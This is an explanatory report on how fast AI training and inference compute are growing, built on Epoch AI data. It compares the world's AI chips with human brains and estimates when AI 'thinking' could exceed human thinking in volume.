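Where it can, Epoch AI estimates training compute by counting operations instead of working from chips and running time, which usually involves a guess about utilisation. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, a forward pass takes 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token. Training takes three times that, and the developers used 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens:

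3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP

The GPT-4 estimate is labeled "speculative". Better-supported estimates are labeled "likely" if their 90% interval extends a factor of 10 either way, or "confident" if it extends a factor of 3.

To find the growth rate, Epoch takes the logarithm of each model's compute and fits a straight line against publication date. Growth by a constant factor gives a straight line, and the slope gives the factor. Epoch then refits the line to 1,000 random resamples of the models to see how much the slope varies. The results depend on which models and years go in, as Epoch AI found with data up to May 2024:

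| Models | Starting from | Growth per year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable models | February 2022 | 4.4 times | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

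(A notable model is one that researchers cite heavily, that set a record, that has many users or that matters historically.)

The interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is wide mainly because it is estimated from only about two years of data. If the estimate at the end of a period is three times too high, the error raises the annual growth factor by 73% over two years, but by only 8% over 14 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also points out that the recent estimates may not be fully independent of the trend, since other estimated trends may have influenced them.

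The table also shows growth among the largest models slowing around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. The rate after 2018 excludes two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3 times a year.

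Growth of 4 to 5 times a year roughly matches the compute used to train GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4 times a year gives a largest run of 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and growth of 5 times gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. This is not an independent test, because the growth rates were estimated partly from the same models. A forecaster with data only up to GPT-3 would have found rates from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on the models chosen, and predicted anything from 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

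Later revisions are similar. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth of training compute at 4.4 times a year since 2010. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI now gives 5 times a year, with an interval of 4 to 6. Over five years, growth of 5 times a year rather than 4 leads to about three times as much compute.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

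Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three parts, using 63 models that were among the ten largest when they came out:

- The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year.
- The speed of each chip grew 1.41 times a year.
- The length of the run grew 1.53 times a year.

Multiplying these gives growth of 3.6 times a year, a little less than the 4.2 times that Epoch measured directly, because many models lack one or more of the three figures. Utilisation may also have improved slightly, but only 22 models had an estimate for it.

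The length of training runs can't keep growing for long. A developer is largely committed to the algorithms it has when a run starts, and after enough months it would do better to start again with newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth it, and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Without longer runs, the growth factor for training compute would drop from 4.2 to about 2.7 unless developers added chips faster.

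Data centre growth gives a slightly higher figure. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, though this is based on only ten past data points. Multiplying by the factor of 1.53 for longer runs gives 5.0, the same as the trend for the largest language models. So if runs stop getting longer and each one stays in a single data centre, 3.3 times a year is a reasonable guess for future growth in training compute.

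Most of the growth comes from spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

### What has happened since Grok 4

Grok 4 came 28 months after GPT-4 and took about 25 times as much computation to train, which is growth of 4 times a year, in line with the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

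If the record had kept growing fivefold a year from there, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. No public estimate is close to that, and even the highest reading of Infobae's account of GPT-6 Astra's hardware gives less than half as much. This isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the most advanced developers no longer publish the information needed to estimate their training compute. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little data on closed models since early 2025.

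There is better evidence that developers had less reason to make the runs bigger for a while. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says that most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Then, around September 2024, researchers found ways to make models reason at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

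In Epoch's example, which uses round numbers, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training by using the new methods in post-training, still for $2 million. It made sense to put extra effort into post-training because it was cheaper, but OpenAI had neither the time nor the data to do that on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

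This kind of saving is temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months. After that, any large increase in post-training would also substantially increase the compute used by the whole run. Epoch therefore expected the old trend to return.

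Grok 4 may already have been close to that point. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computation for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for Grok 3's. If the rest of the training was the same for both models, Epoch's totals of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 imply that reinforcement learning made up about a third of Grok 4's training computation. This estimate is rough because Epoch's total for Grok 4 relies on a guess about how much xAI scaled up the training.

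Reinforcement learning could take up half of a training run's chip time with only a third of the operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, about half of what it assumes for pre-training, so each operation takes about twice as long.

The hardware for much larger runs exists. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about nine times the total used to train Grok 4. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 because of safety concerns, but those pauses lasted weeks.

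### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Researchers measure this by comparing how much training compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance in different years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a test score that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach takes 10^24 FLOP two years later.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. It reports about 3 times a year for image recognition, a similar rate for language, and about 6 times a year in a newer estimate that combines many benchmarks. The AlexNet study that Cotra relied on found only 1.7 times a year. Over five years, annual rates of 1.7, 3 and 6 times compound to gains of about 14, 240 and 7,800 times, so these estimates differ far more than those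 for physical compute.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of target, as it did with Cotra's forecast, and the studies of language models cover fewer years than those of image recognition. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many small changes and only a minority to breakthroughs like the transformer.

Effective compute combines the gains from hardware, money and algorithms in one number. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors:

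1.5 (computation per dollar) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 11

They round this down to 10 times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gets a figure over 10, by multiplying 4.5 for physical compute by 3 for algorithms. It then multiplies by another 3, an informal estimate by Anthropic, for improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompting and the use of tools, which brings the total to more than 30. Combining that last factor with the 6 times a year could count some improvements twice, because benchmark scores of finished models may already include them.

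Physical training compute is growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by somewhere between 1.7 and 6, so effective compute could be growing by a factor of 7 to 30 a year.

### Why effective compute doesn't convert into human years

The brain estimate is a number of operations per second, so it can only divide a number of operations that a computer carried out. Effective compute is the number that older algorithms would have needed to get the same result. It depends on which year's algorithms one picks as the reference, as Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP shows, with a gain of 3 times a year:

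| Reference year | Effective compute | Divided by a brain-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 (physical compute) | 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 years |
| 2020 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 3.8 million years |
| 2012 | 8 × 10^32 | 25 billion years |

The last figure is longer than the universe has existed. xAI's chips did the same work in all three rows.

If a new algorithm gets three times as much out of each operation, we could count the model as having done three times as much thinking. To compare that with human thinking, we would also have to measure the brain in the operations of a particular year, such as 2012 or 2020, and nobody knows how to do that. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second assumes whatever software would do the brain's work at that speed, and that software isn't tied to any year's algorithms. Effective compute is useful for comparing AI models with each other, or with a target that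 has a reference year, as Cotra's anchors do.

### Limits on a run in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030, assuming that runs last two to nine months.

| Constraint | Assumed supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
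| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Today's way of connecting chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be possible, and that power would probably be the first constraint to matter. Such a run would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Compared with the brains of eight billion people, it would still be short:

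2 × 10^29 ÷ (8 × 10^24 FLOP/s) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

**Power.** Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. However, Epoch AI expected chips to be 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to use half the energy of 16-bit, and the run to last 3 times as long. It would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024. A later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

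**Data.** At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND formula becomes 0.3 × D², so ten times the data allows a hundred times the compute. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then need about 800 trillion tokens, more than 50 times what Llama used. Epoch estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, or 670 trillion tokens, and will grow by half by 2030. One run would need most of that text, including much that developers now discard. Repeating good text would help, as would training on images and video, which Epoch thinks could triple the supply.

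**Latency** limits the size of training runs because a model has to finish one training step before it starts the next, and each step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. Developers can process more tokens per step, but past a certain size the model learns less and less from the extra tokens. Moving data between chips may become a problem well before latency sets a hard limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts this point at about 10^28 FLOP, though larger steps might get around it.

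### How the limits look in 2026

The power available for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. In its 2024 study, Epoch projected that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030, with 8 available for one company's largest training run. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and according to Epoch, OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. That is only a forecast, and a site of around a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

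The tightest parts of the chip supply chain have been high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and the packaging step that joins the two. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that these would limit growth in chip production to 1.65 times a year. Counting improvements in the chips, it projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25 times a year. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Supply is still short of demand, as shown by a rise of about 30% in the price of renting a chip in the first months of 2026. Dean also expected the factories that make the processors to reach capacity after 2027, which would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year.

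At 40% utilisation, a nine-month run at Epoch's ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 21 million H100-equivalents, or half as many with 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its fleet grows 2.5 times a year, well below the recent rate of 4 times a year, half the fleet would be enough by the middle of 2029, in time to finish a run in 2030. A tenth of the fleet wouldn't be enough until 2031. In 2024, OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research and development compute budget on final training runs, so reaching the ceiling by 2030 would probably require giving those runs a larger share of compute as well as adding chips.

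The run itself looks affordable. Multiplying Grok 4's $490 million cost by 400, and assuming chips become 1.5 times as cost-effective each year for five years, gives about $27 billion, less than the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Buying the hardware would cost far more, over $300 billion at Dean's projected price for 2027, and a developer would have to use it for other work before and after the run to pay for it.

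Growth of 4 times a year seems harder to sustain for a leading company's total computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once they can't take a larger share, the total has to quadruple every year to sustain their growth, which would require industry spending to more than double annually. Epoch starts from spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world economy. Epoch thinks that could only happen if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

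Larger clusters also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to the lead time, which would delay a cluster due around 2030 on the current trend until about 2035. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their chips.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. At that pace, it would take 20 to 25 years to match the increase in scale of the six years after ChatGPT's release.

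## How many human brains would today's AI hardware equal?

Today's AI hardware would equal about 34 million human brains, or 0.4% of the world's population, if every AI chip ran at its rated speed and matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Counting only the operations that chips actually perform while running finished models gives a much lower figure, perhaps 750,000 to 4.5 million brains. Counting copies of models gives larger numbers, and by one way of counting words, AI already processes more in a day than people speak.

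### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. It converts different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, so they can be added up. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

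Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, gives a higher figure of 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from about 2.5 million in early 2024. Cuofano writes a business newsletter, but a separate count supports the number. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing speed. Each is about as fast as 2.5 H100s:

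3.4 million × 2.5 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 21 million H100-equivalents

The growth rate of the stock of AI hardware depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts growth in the stock at 2.6 times for the year to mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If sales keep growing at the current rate, growth in the stock will gradually fall to match it, so 2.5 times a year is probably the best guide to the near future.

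At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the stock rises from 21.3 million to about 34 million in the half year to mid-2026. Dean's 2025 forecast started from 10 million and would have reached about 28 million by then.

34 million H100-equivalents × 10^15 FLOP/s = 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 34 million brains

An H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit. If 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough to do what a brain does, the estimate doubles to 68 million human brains.

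Most of Epoch's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Its totals include chips that customers have received but not yet installed and chips that have gone out of service, but they exclude chips from smaller manufacturers. All of this matters much less than the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does.

### How much of the hardware is running models?

Chips spend much of their time waiting, and many of them are training models or running experiments. Denain and colleagues estimated that 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference in 2025, and that the chips doing it reached 5 to 30% of their rated speed. If the rest of the world were like OpenAI:

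- low: 34 million × 0.44 × 0.05 ≈ 750,000 brains
- high: 34 million × 0.44 × 0.30 ≈ 4.5 million brains

This assumption is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and the other users may divide theirs quite differently.

Training should arguably be included too, because a brain learns and acts with the same cells and Carlsmith's estimate covers both. At 30 to 50% of rated speed, the remaining 56% of the chips would add 6 to 10 million brains.

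The table shows how the count changes with the brain estimate.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | All chips at rated speed | Inference only, as performed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 3.4 billion brains | 75 to 450 million |
| 10^15 | 34 million | 750,000 to 4.5 million |
| 10^17 | 340,000 | 7,500 to 45,000 |
| 10^21 | 34 | Fewer than 5 |

At the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match a human brain, the rated speed of the world's AI chips equals the brains of more than 40% of humanity. At the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range, the same chips equal the brains of one classroom of people.

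### How many copies can a training cluster run?

Another approach is to count instances, or running copies of a model. By the 6ND and 2N approximations, the machines that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds can process three times as many tokens per second when they run it:

(6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens per second

The number of parameters, N, cancels out. A larger model takes more machines to train within a given time, and running each copy takes more machines by the same factor.

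Take a run on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B used, that lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

3 × (1.5 × 10^13) ÷ (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 million tokens per second

If each copy processes 10 tokens per second, or 450 words a minute, the training hardware could run 580,000 copies. If the model were trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was, the number would be 1.4 million. Doing the same training in less time also raises the number, because it takes more machines.

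*Counting AGIs*, a forum post, quotes an estimate that GPT-4's training hardware could run about 300,000 copies of the model, each producing 10 words per second. This roughly agrees with the formula, which gives about 430,000 copies at that speed for the 15-trillion-token example. But GPT-4's training did only as much computation per second as about 2,400 brains. The number of copies is over a hundred times higher because each copy uses less than 1% of a brain's computation.

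Holden Karnofsky made a version of this argument on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He wrote that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. His number is so large because he assumed a far larger training run. At the central brain estimate, 300 million brain-years is 10^31 FLOP, or 20,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

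*Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected that by about 2027 the hardware used for a training run could run millions of instances of the model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. If they reach 30 to 50% of their rated speed in training and 5 to 30% in inference, the estimate of 580,000 copies could fall to as low as 58,000. The formula also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of the training text itself and the run already includes a lot of inference.

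### Why memory lowers the number

Chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, and it can't start on the next token until it has finished the current one.

Llama 3.1 405B's parameters take up 405 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits each. If every copy of the model read them separately for each token, a copy writing 10 tokens per second would read about 4 terabytes per second. All the world's AI chips together can read 70 million terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, enough for about 17 million copies. By arithmetic speed alone, 21 million H100-equivalents could run 2.6 billion copies.

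Developers recover much of this difference by batching, or reading the parameters once and using them for many conversations at the same time. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. It runs on a rack of 72 GB200 chips that together can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading the 500 gigabytes of parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds. That produces one token for a single conversation, while a batch of 870 conversations produces 870 tokens in about 1.3 milliseconds.

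The extra 0.4 milliseconds is spent reading the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the time it takes to read them. Caches also grow with the length of the text. Processing the input is less of a problem, because the model can process thousands of input tokens at once and use each parameter for all of them.

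It also helps to process one user's input while the chips wait for memory on another user's output, and to have a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead for the large model to check in one pass. After calibrating its calculation against 111 test runs, Epoch estimated that the rack could write about 400,000 tokens per second. The 2N formula would allow 11 million. Much of the gap comes from reading, since Epoch assumes eight input tokens for every output token. Input and output together come to 3.6 million tokens per second, about a third of the formula's figure.

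Epoch's estimates of the output from all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 depend heavily on how much text each request includes. The last column divides that output by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch assumes users would accept.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Copies running at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 (ordinary use) | 20 billion | 570 million |
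| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 (long coding session) | 500 million | 14 million |

An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents need long inputs because they keep rereading files and records of what they have done.

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they miss improvements in memory. Li found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The 4.6 figure uses an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each already has 262,000 tokens in its cache, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this index, a GB300 is worth eight of Nvidia's older H200s. But the index measures potential, and in a test with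 another model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the calculated output. Epoch also expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next generation improves on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

### Digital workers

Denain and colleagues estimated how many people's worth of tokens OpenAI could produce. In October 2025, they estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, performing about 10^25 FLOP a day, and that a GPT-5 token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. They combined these figures with an estimate based on ChatGPT's usage to get about 19 trillion tokens a day.

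They then needed the number of tokens in a person's working day, and tried two approaches:

- People think at perhaps 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis OpenAI could run 80 million workers.
- On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. A working day is then 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers.

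Together these gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. (The tens of millions mentioned earlier come from Denain and colleagues' abstract and are closer to the result for thinking speed.) Dividing the same hardware's daily operations by those of a brain gives about 100,000. Denain and colleagues describe that as around 500 times smaller than their own estimate, although 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.

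*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer estimate that includes chips manufacturers haven't made yet. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, from 2025 through 2027. It converts the memory into GB300-equivalents and multiplies by the number of agents each could run, which gives the 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents mentioned earlier. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so agents that never stop would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

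Copies can also differ in speed. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Their combined speed would equal that of 50 million people, but they could pursue only a million lines of work at once.

### Words per day

In February 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, or 0.1% of the roughly 100 trillion he gave for all the people on Earth. The human total works out to about 12,500 words per person per day.

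Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI was generating 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 14 trillion words, so its output had grown to about 14% of the human total in under two years. The estimate is uncertain. The part based on usage assumes an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which is much longer than most replies, so that average presumably includes a lot of reasoning that users never see.

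In July 2025, Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 33 trillion a day. By May 2026, it claimed 1.2 billion per second, or about 104 trillion a day. Epoch describes Google's growth as around tenfold a year, but these two figures imply about fourfold.

Epoch cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers together. That is about 440 trillion tokens a day, or 330 trillion words, more than three times Altman's figure for humanity.

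But most of those tokens are text that models read, while Altman counted words that people and OpenAI's models produced. The providers' totals don't separate input from output, so the table below applies the three input lengths from Epoch's calculation. The last column assumes that 8 billion people think at 380 words a minute for 16 waking hours, or about 2,900 trillion words a day in total.

| What counts for AI | Words a day | Share of words people produce | Share of words people think |
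| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything read and written | 330 trillion | 330% | 11% |
| Written only, if models read 8 tokens per token written | 37 trillion | 37% | 1.3% |
| Written only, if they read 25 | 13 trillion | 13% | 0.4% |
| Written only, if they read 128 | 2.5 trillion | 2.5% | 0.09% |

The 330% figure is an unfair comparison because it includes reading by AI but not by people. Most words people say have at least one listener, so human speaking and listening together probably total at least 200 trillion words a day, excluding reading.

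Token counts overstate how much new text AI models read. When an agent takes another step, the provider usually counts the whole conversation so far as input again, although the chips can reuse stored, or cached, results from the previous step. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. That leaves at most 1.1 trillion tokens that the agents wrote or read for the first time. At one consultancy, 96% of its agents' input in September was earlier conversation.

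### Is a token comparable to a moment of thought?

One objection to counting tokens is that each takes very little computation. If arithmetic were the only limit, hardware with the speed of one brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, could run Llama 3.1 405B at about 1,200 tokens per second, GPT-5 at 1,700 to 10,000, and Kimi K2.6 at about 16,000. A person thinking at 380 words a minute goes through the equivalent of about 8 tokens per second. The brain therefore performs 200 to 1,200 times as many operations per token of thought as GPT-5 does per token of text.

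This is why OpenAI's hardware looked like 80 million workers by thinking speed and only 100,000 brains by computation. (Part of the gap is also that workers think for eight hours a day in this calculation, while the brains run for 24.)

Most of a brain's activity goes to things other than putting thoughts into words, such as seeing, keeping the body upright and noticing that someone has come into the room. If we attribute only a tenth of its computation to language, as the 2022 comparison of animals and machines did, the gap with GPT-5 shrinks to a factor of 20 to 120. If this objection is right, a billion tokens still represents much less thinking than a billion words passing through human minds.

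The reply is that the output matters, rather than the amount of computation behind it. Someone who spends two minutes multiplying two long numbers by hand uses about 10^17 operations at the central brain estimate. A calculator gets the same answer with a tiny fraction of that. Similarly, a usable translation still serves the customer if a model wrote it with a thousandth of the computation that a translator's brain performs.

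This seems right, but the amount of work done per token also varies. At 240,000 tokens per working day, a person thinks about 30,000 tokens an hour, while GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many on programming work that would take a person an hour. For translation, Denain and colleagues say GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would use for the same job.

If internal work doesn't matter, as the reply implies, then we also shouldn't count a model's hidden reasoning or the words that go through people's heads. We should instead compare AI's finished text with the 100 trillion words a day that people produce. AI's share would then be smaller than the table's figures for written tokens, which include hidden reasoning.

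## When would AI thinking exceed human thinking in volume?

AI thinking would exceed human thinking in volume sometime between 2025 and the late 2030s or later, depending mostly on what one counts. If AI hardware keeps growing 2.5 times a year, in about 2032 its total rated speed would match that of all living human brains, using the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. AI systems already process more tokens than people speak, though they probably still write fewer.

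All of these dates come from one formula. Call the AI total A, the human total H, and the factor by which the AI total grows each year g. After t years the AI total is A × g^t. Setting that equal to H and solving for t gives:

years to crossing = ln(H ÷ A) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the human total is 100 times the AI total, and the AI total grows tenfold a year, the AI total will match the human total in two years. The formula treats the human total as fixed, which is close enough because the world's population grows by less than 1% a year.

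### Hardware measured in brains

Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s make 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The world's AI chips had a combined rated speed of about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s in mid-2026, so at 2.5 times a year:

ln(8 × 10^24 ÷ 3.4 × 10^22) ÷ ln(2.5) = 5.46 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 6 years, or mid-2032

That starting figure includes chips that customers have bought but not switched on. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. It suggests growth of 2 to 3 times for 2026. Starting from 16 million and growing 2.3 times a year, AI thinking would exceed human thinking after ln(500) ÷ ln(2.3), or 7.5 years, in mid-2033.

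The table shows the year when AI thinking would exceed human thinking in volume, for different brain estimates and growth rates. The growth rate of 3.3 is the average since 2022 that Epoch AI found in earlier data, and 1.5 is roughly how fast AI chips improve per dollar.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | 16 million at end of 2025, growing 2.3 times a year | 34 million in mid-2026, growing 1.5 times | 34 million, growing 2.5 times | 34 million, growing 3.3 times |
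| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 2027 | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10^15 | 2033 | 2039 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10^17 | 2038 | 2051 | 2037 | 2034 |
| 10^21 | 2050 | 2074 | 2047 | 2042 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the crossing by the same amount, which is 2.5 years if hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and 2.8 years if it grows 2.3-fold. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move the date just as far. An error in the growth rate matters more the further away the crossing is. Raising the rate from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year makes the crossing less than three months earlier if the brain estimate is 10^13 FLOP/s, but five years earlier if it is 10^21.

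If we count only the computation used to run finished models, today's AI hardware equals 750,000 to 4.5 million human brains. AI thinking would then exceed human thinking in volume in 8 to 10 years instead of 6, provided that running models keeps its present share of the hardware.

Growth of 2.5 times a year may not hold even in the short run. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and could come from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

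Electricity is a bigger problem for the 2032 date. An H100 draws 700 watts, so eight billion of them would draw 5,600 gigawatts. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. Even if chips become four times as energy-efficient, as Epoch expected by 2030, the total would be 2,800 gigawatts, about four fifths of the world's current electricity generation. If 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough for a brain's work, half the chips would do, but 1,400 gigawatts is still 70 times what all US data centres used in 2024. At the central brain estimate, 2032 looks early. At the lower estimate of 10^13, the crossing needs a hundredth as much hardware, and power is much less of an obstacle.

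Growth could also slow because companies stop raising their spending. This would delay the crossing, but a fixed budget would still buy more computing power each year. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year until the end of 2028 and annual spending then stays flat, while chips become 1.3 to 1.5 times as cost-effective each year, the crossing at 10^15 FLOP/s falls between 2035 and 2037.

### Kurzweil's 2045

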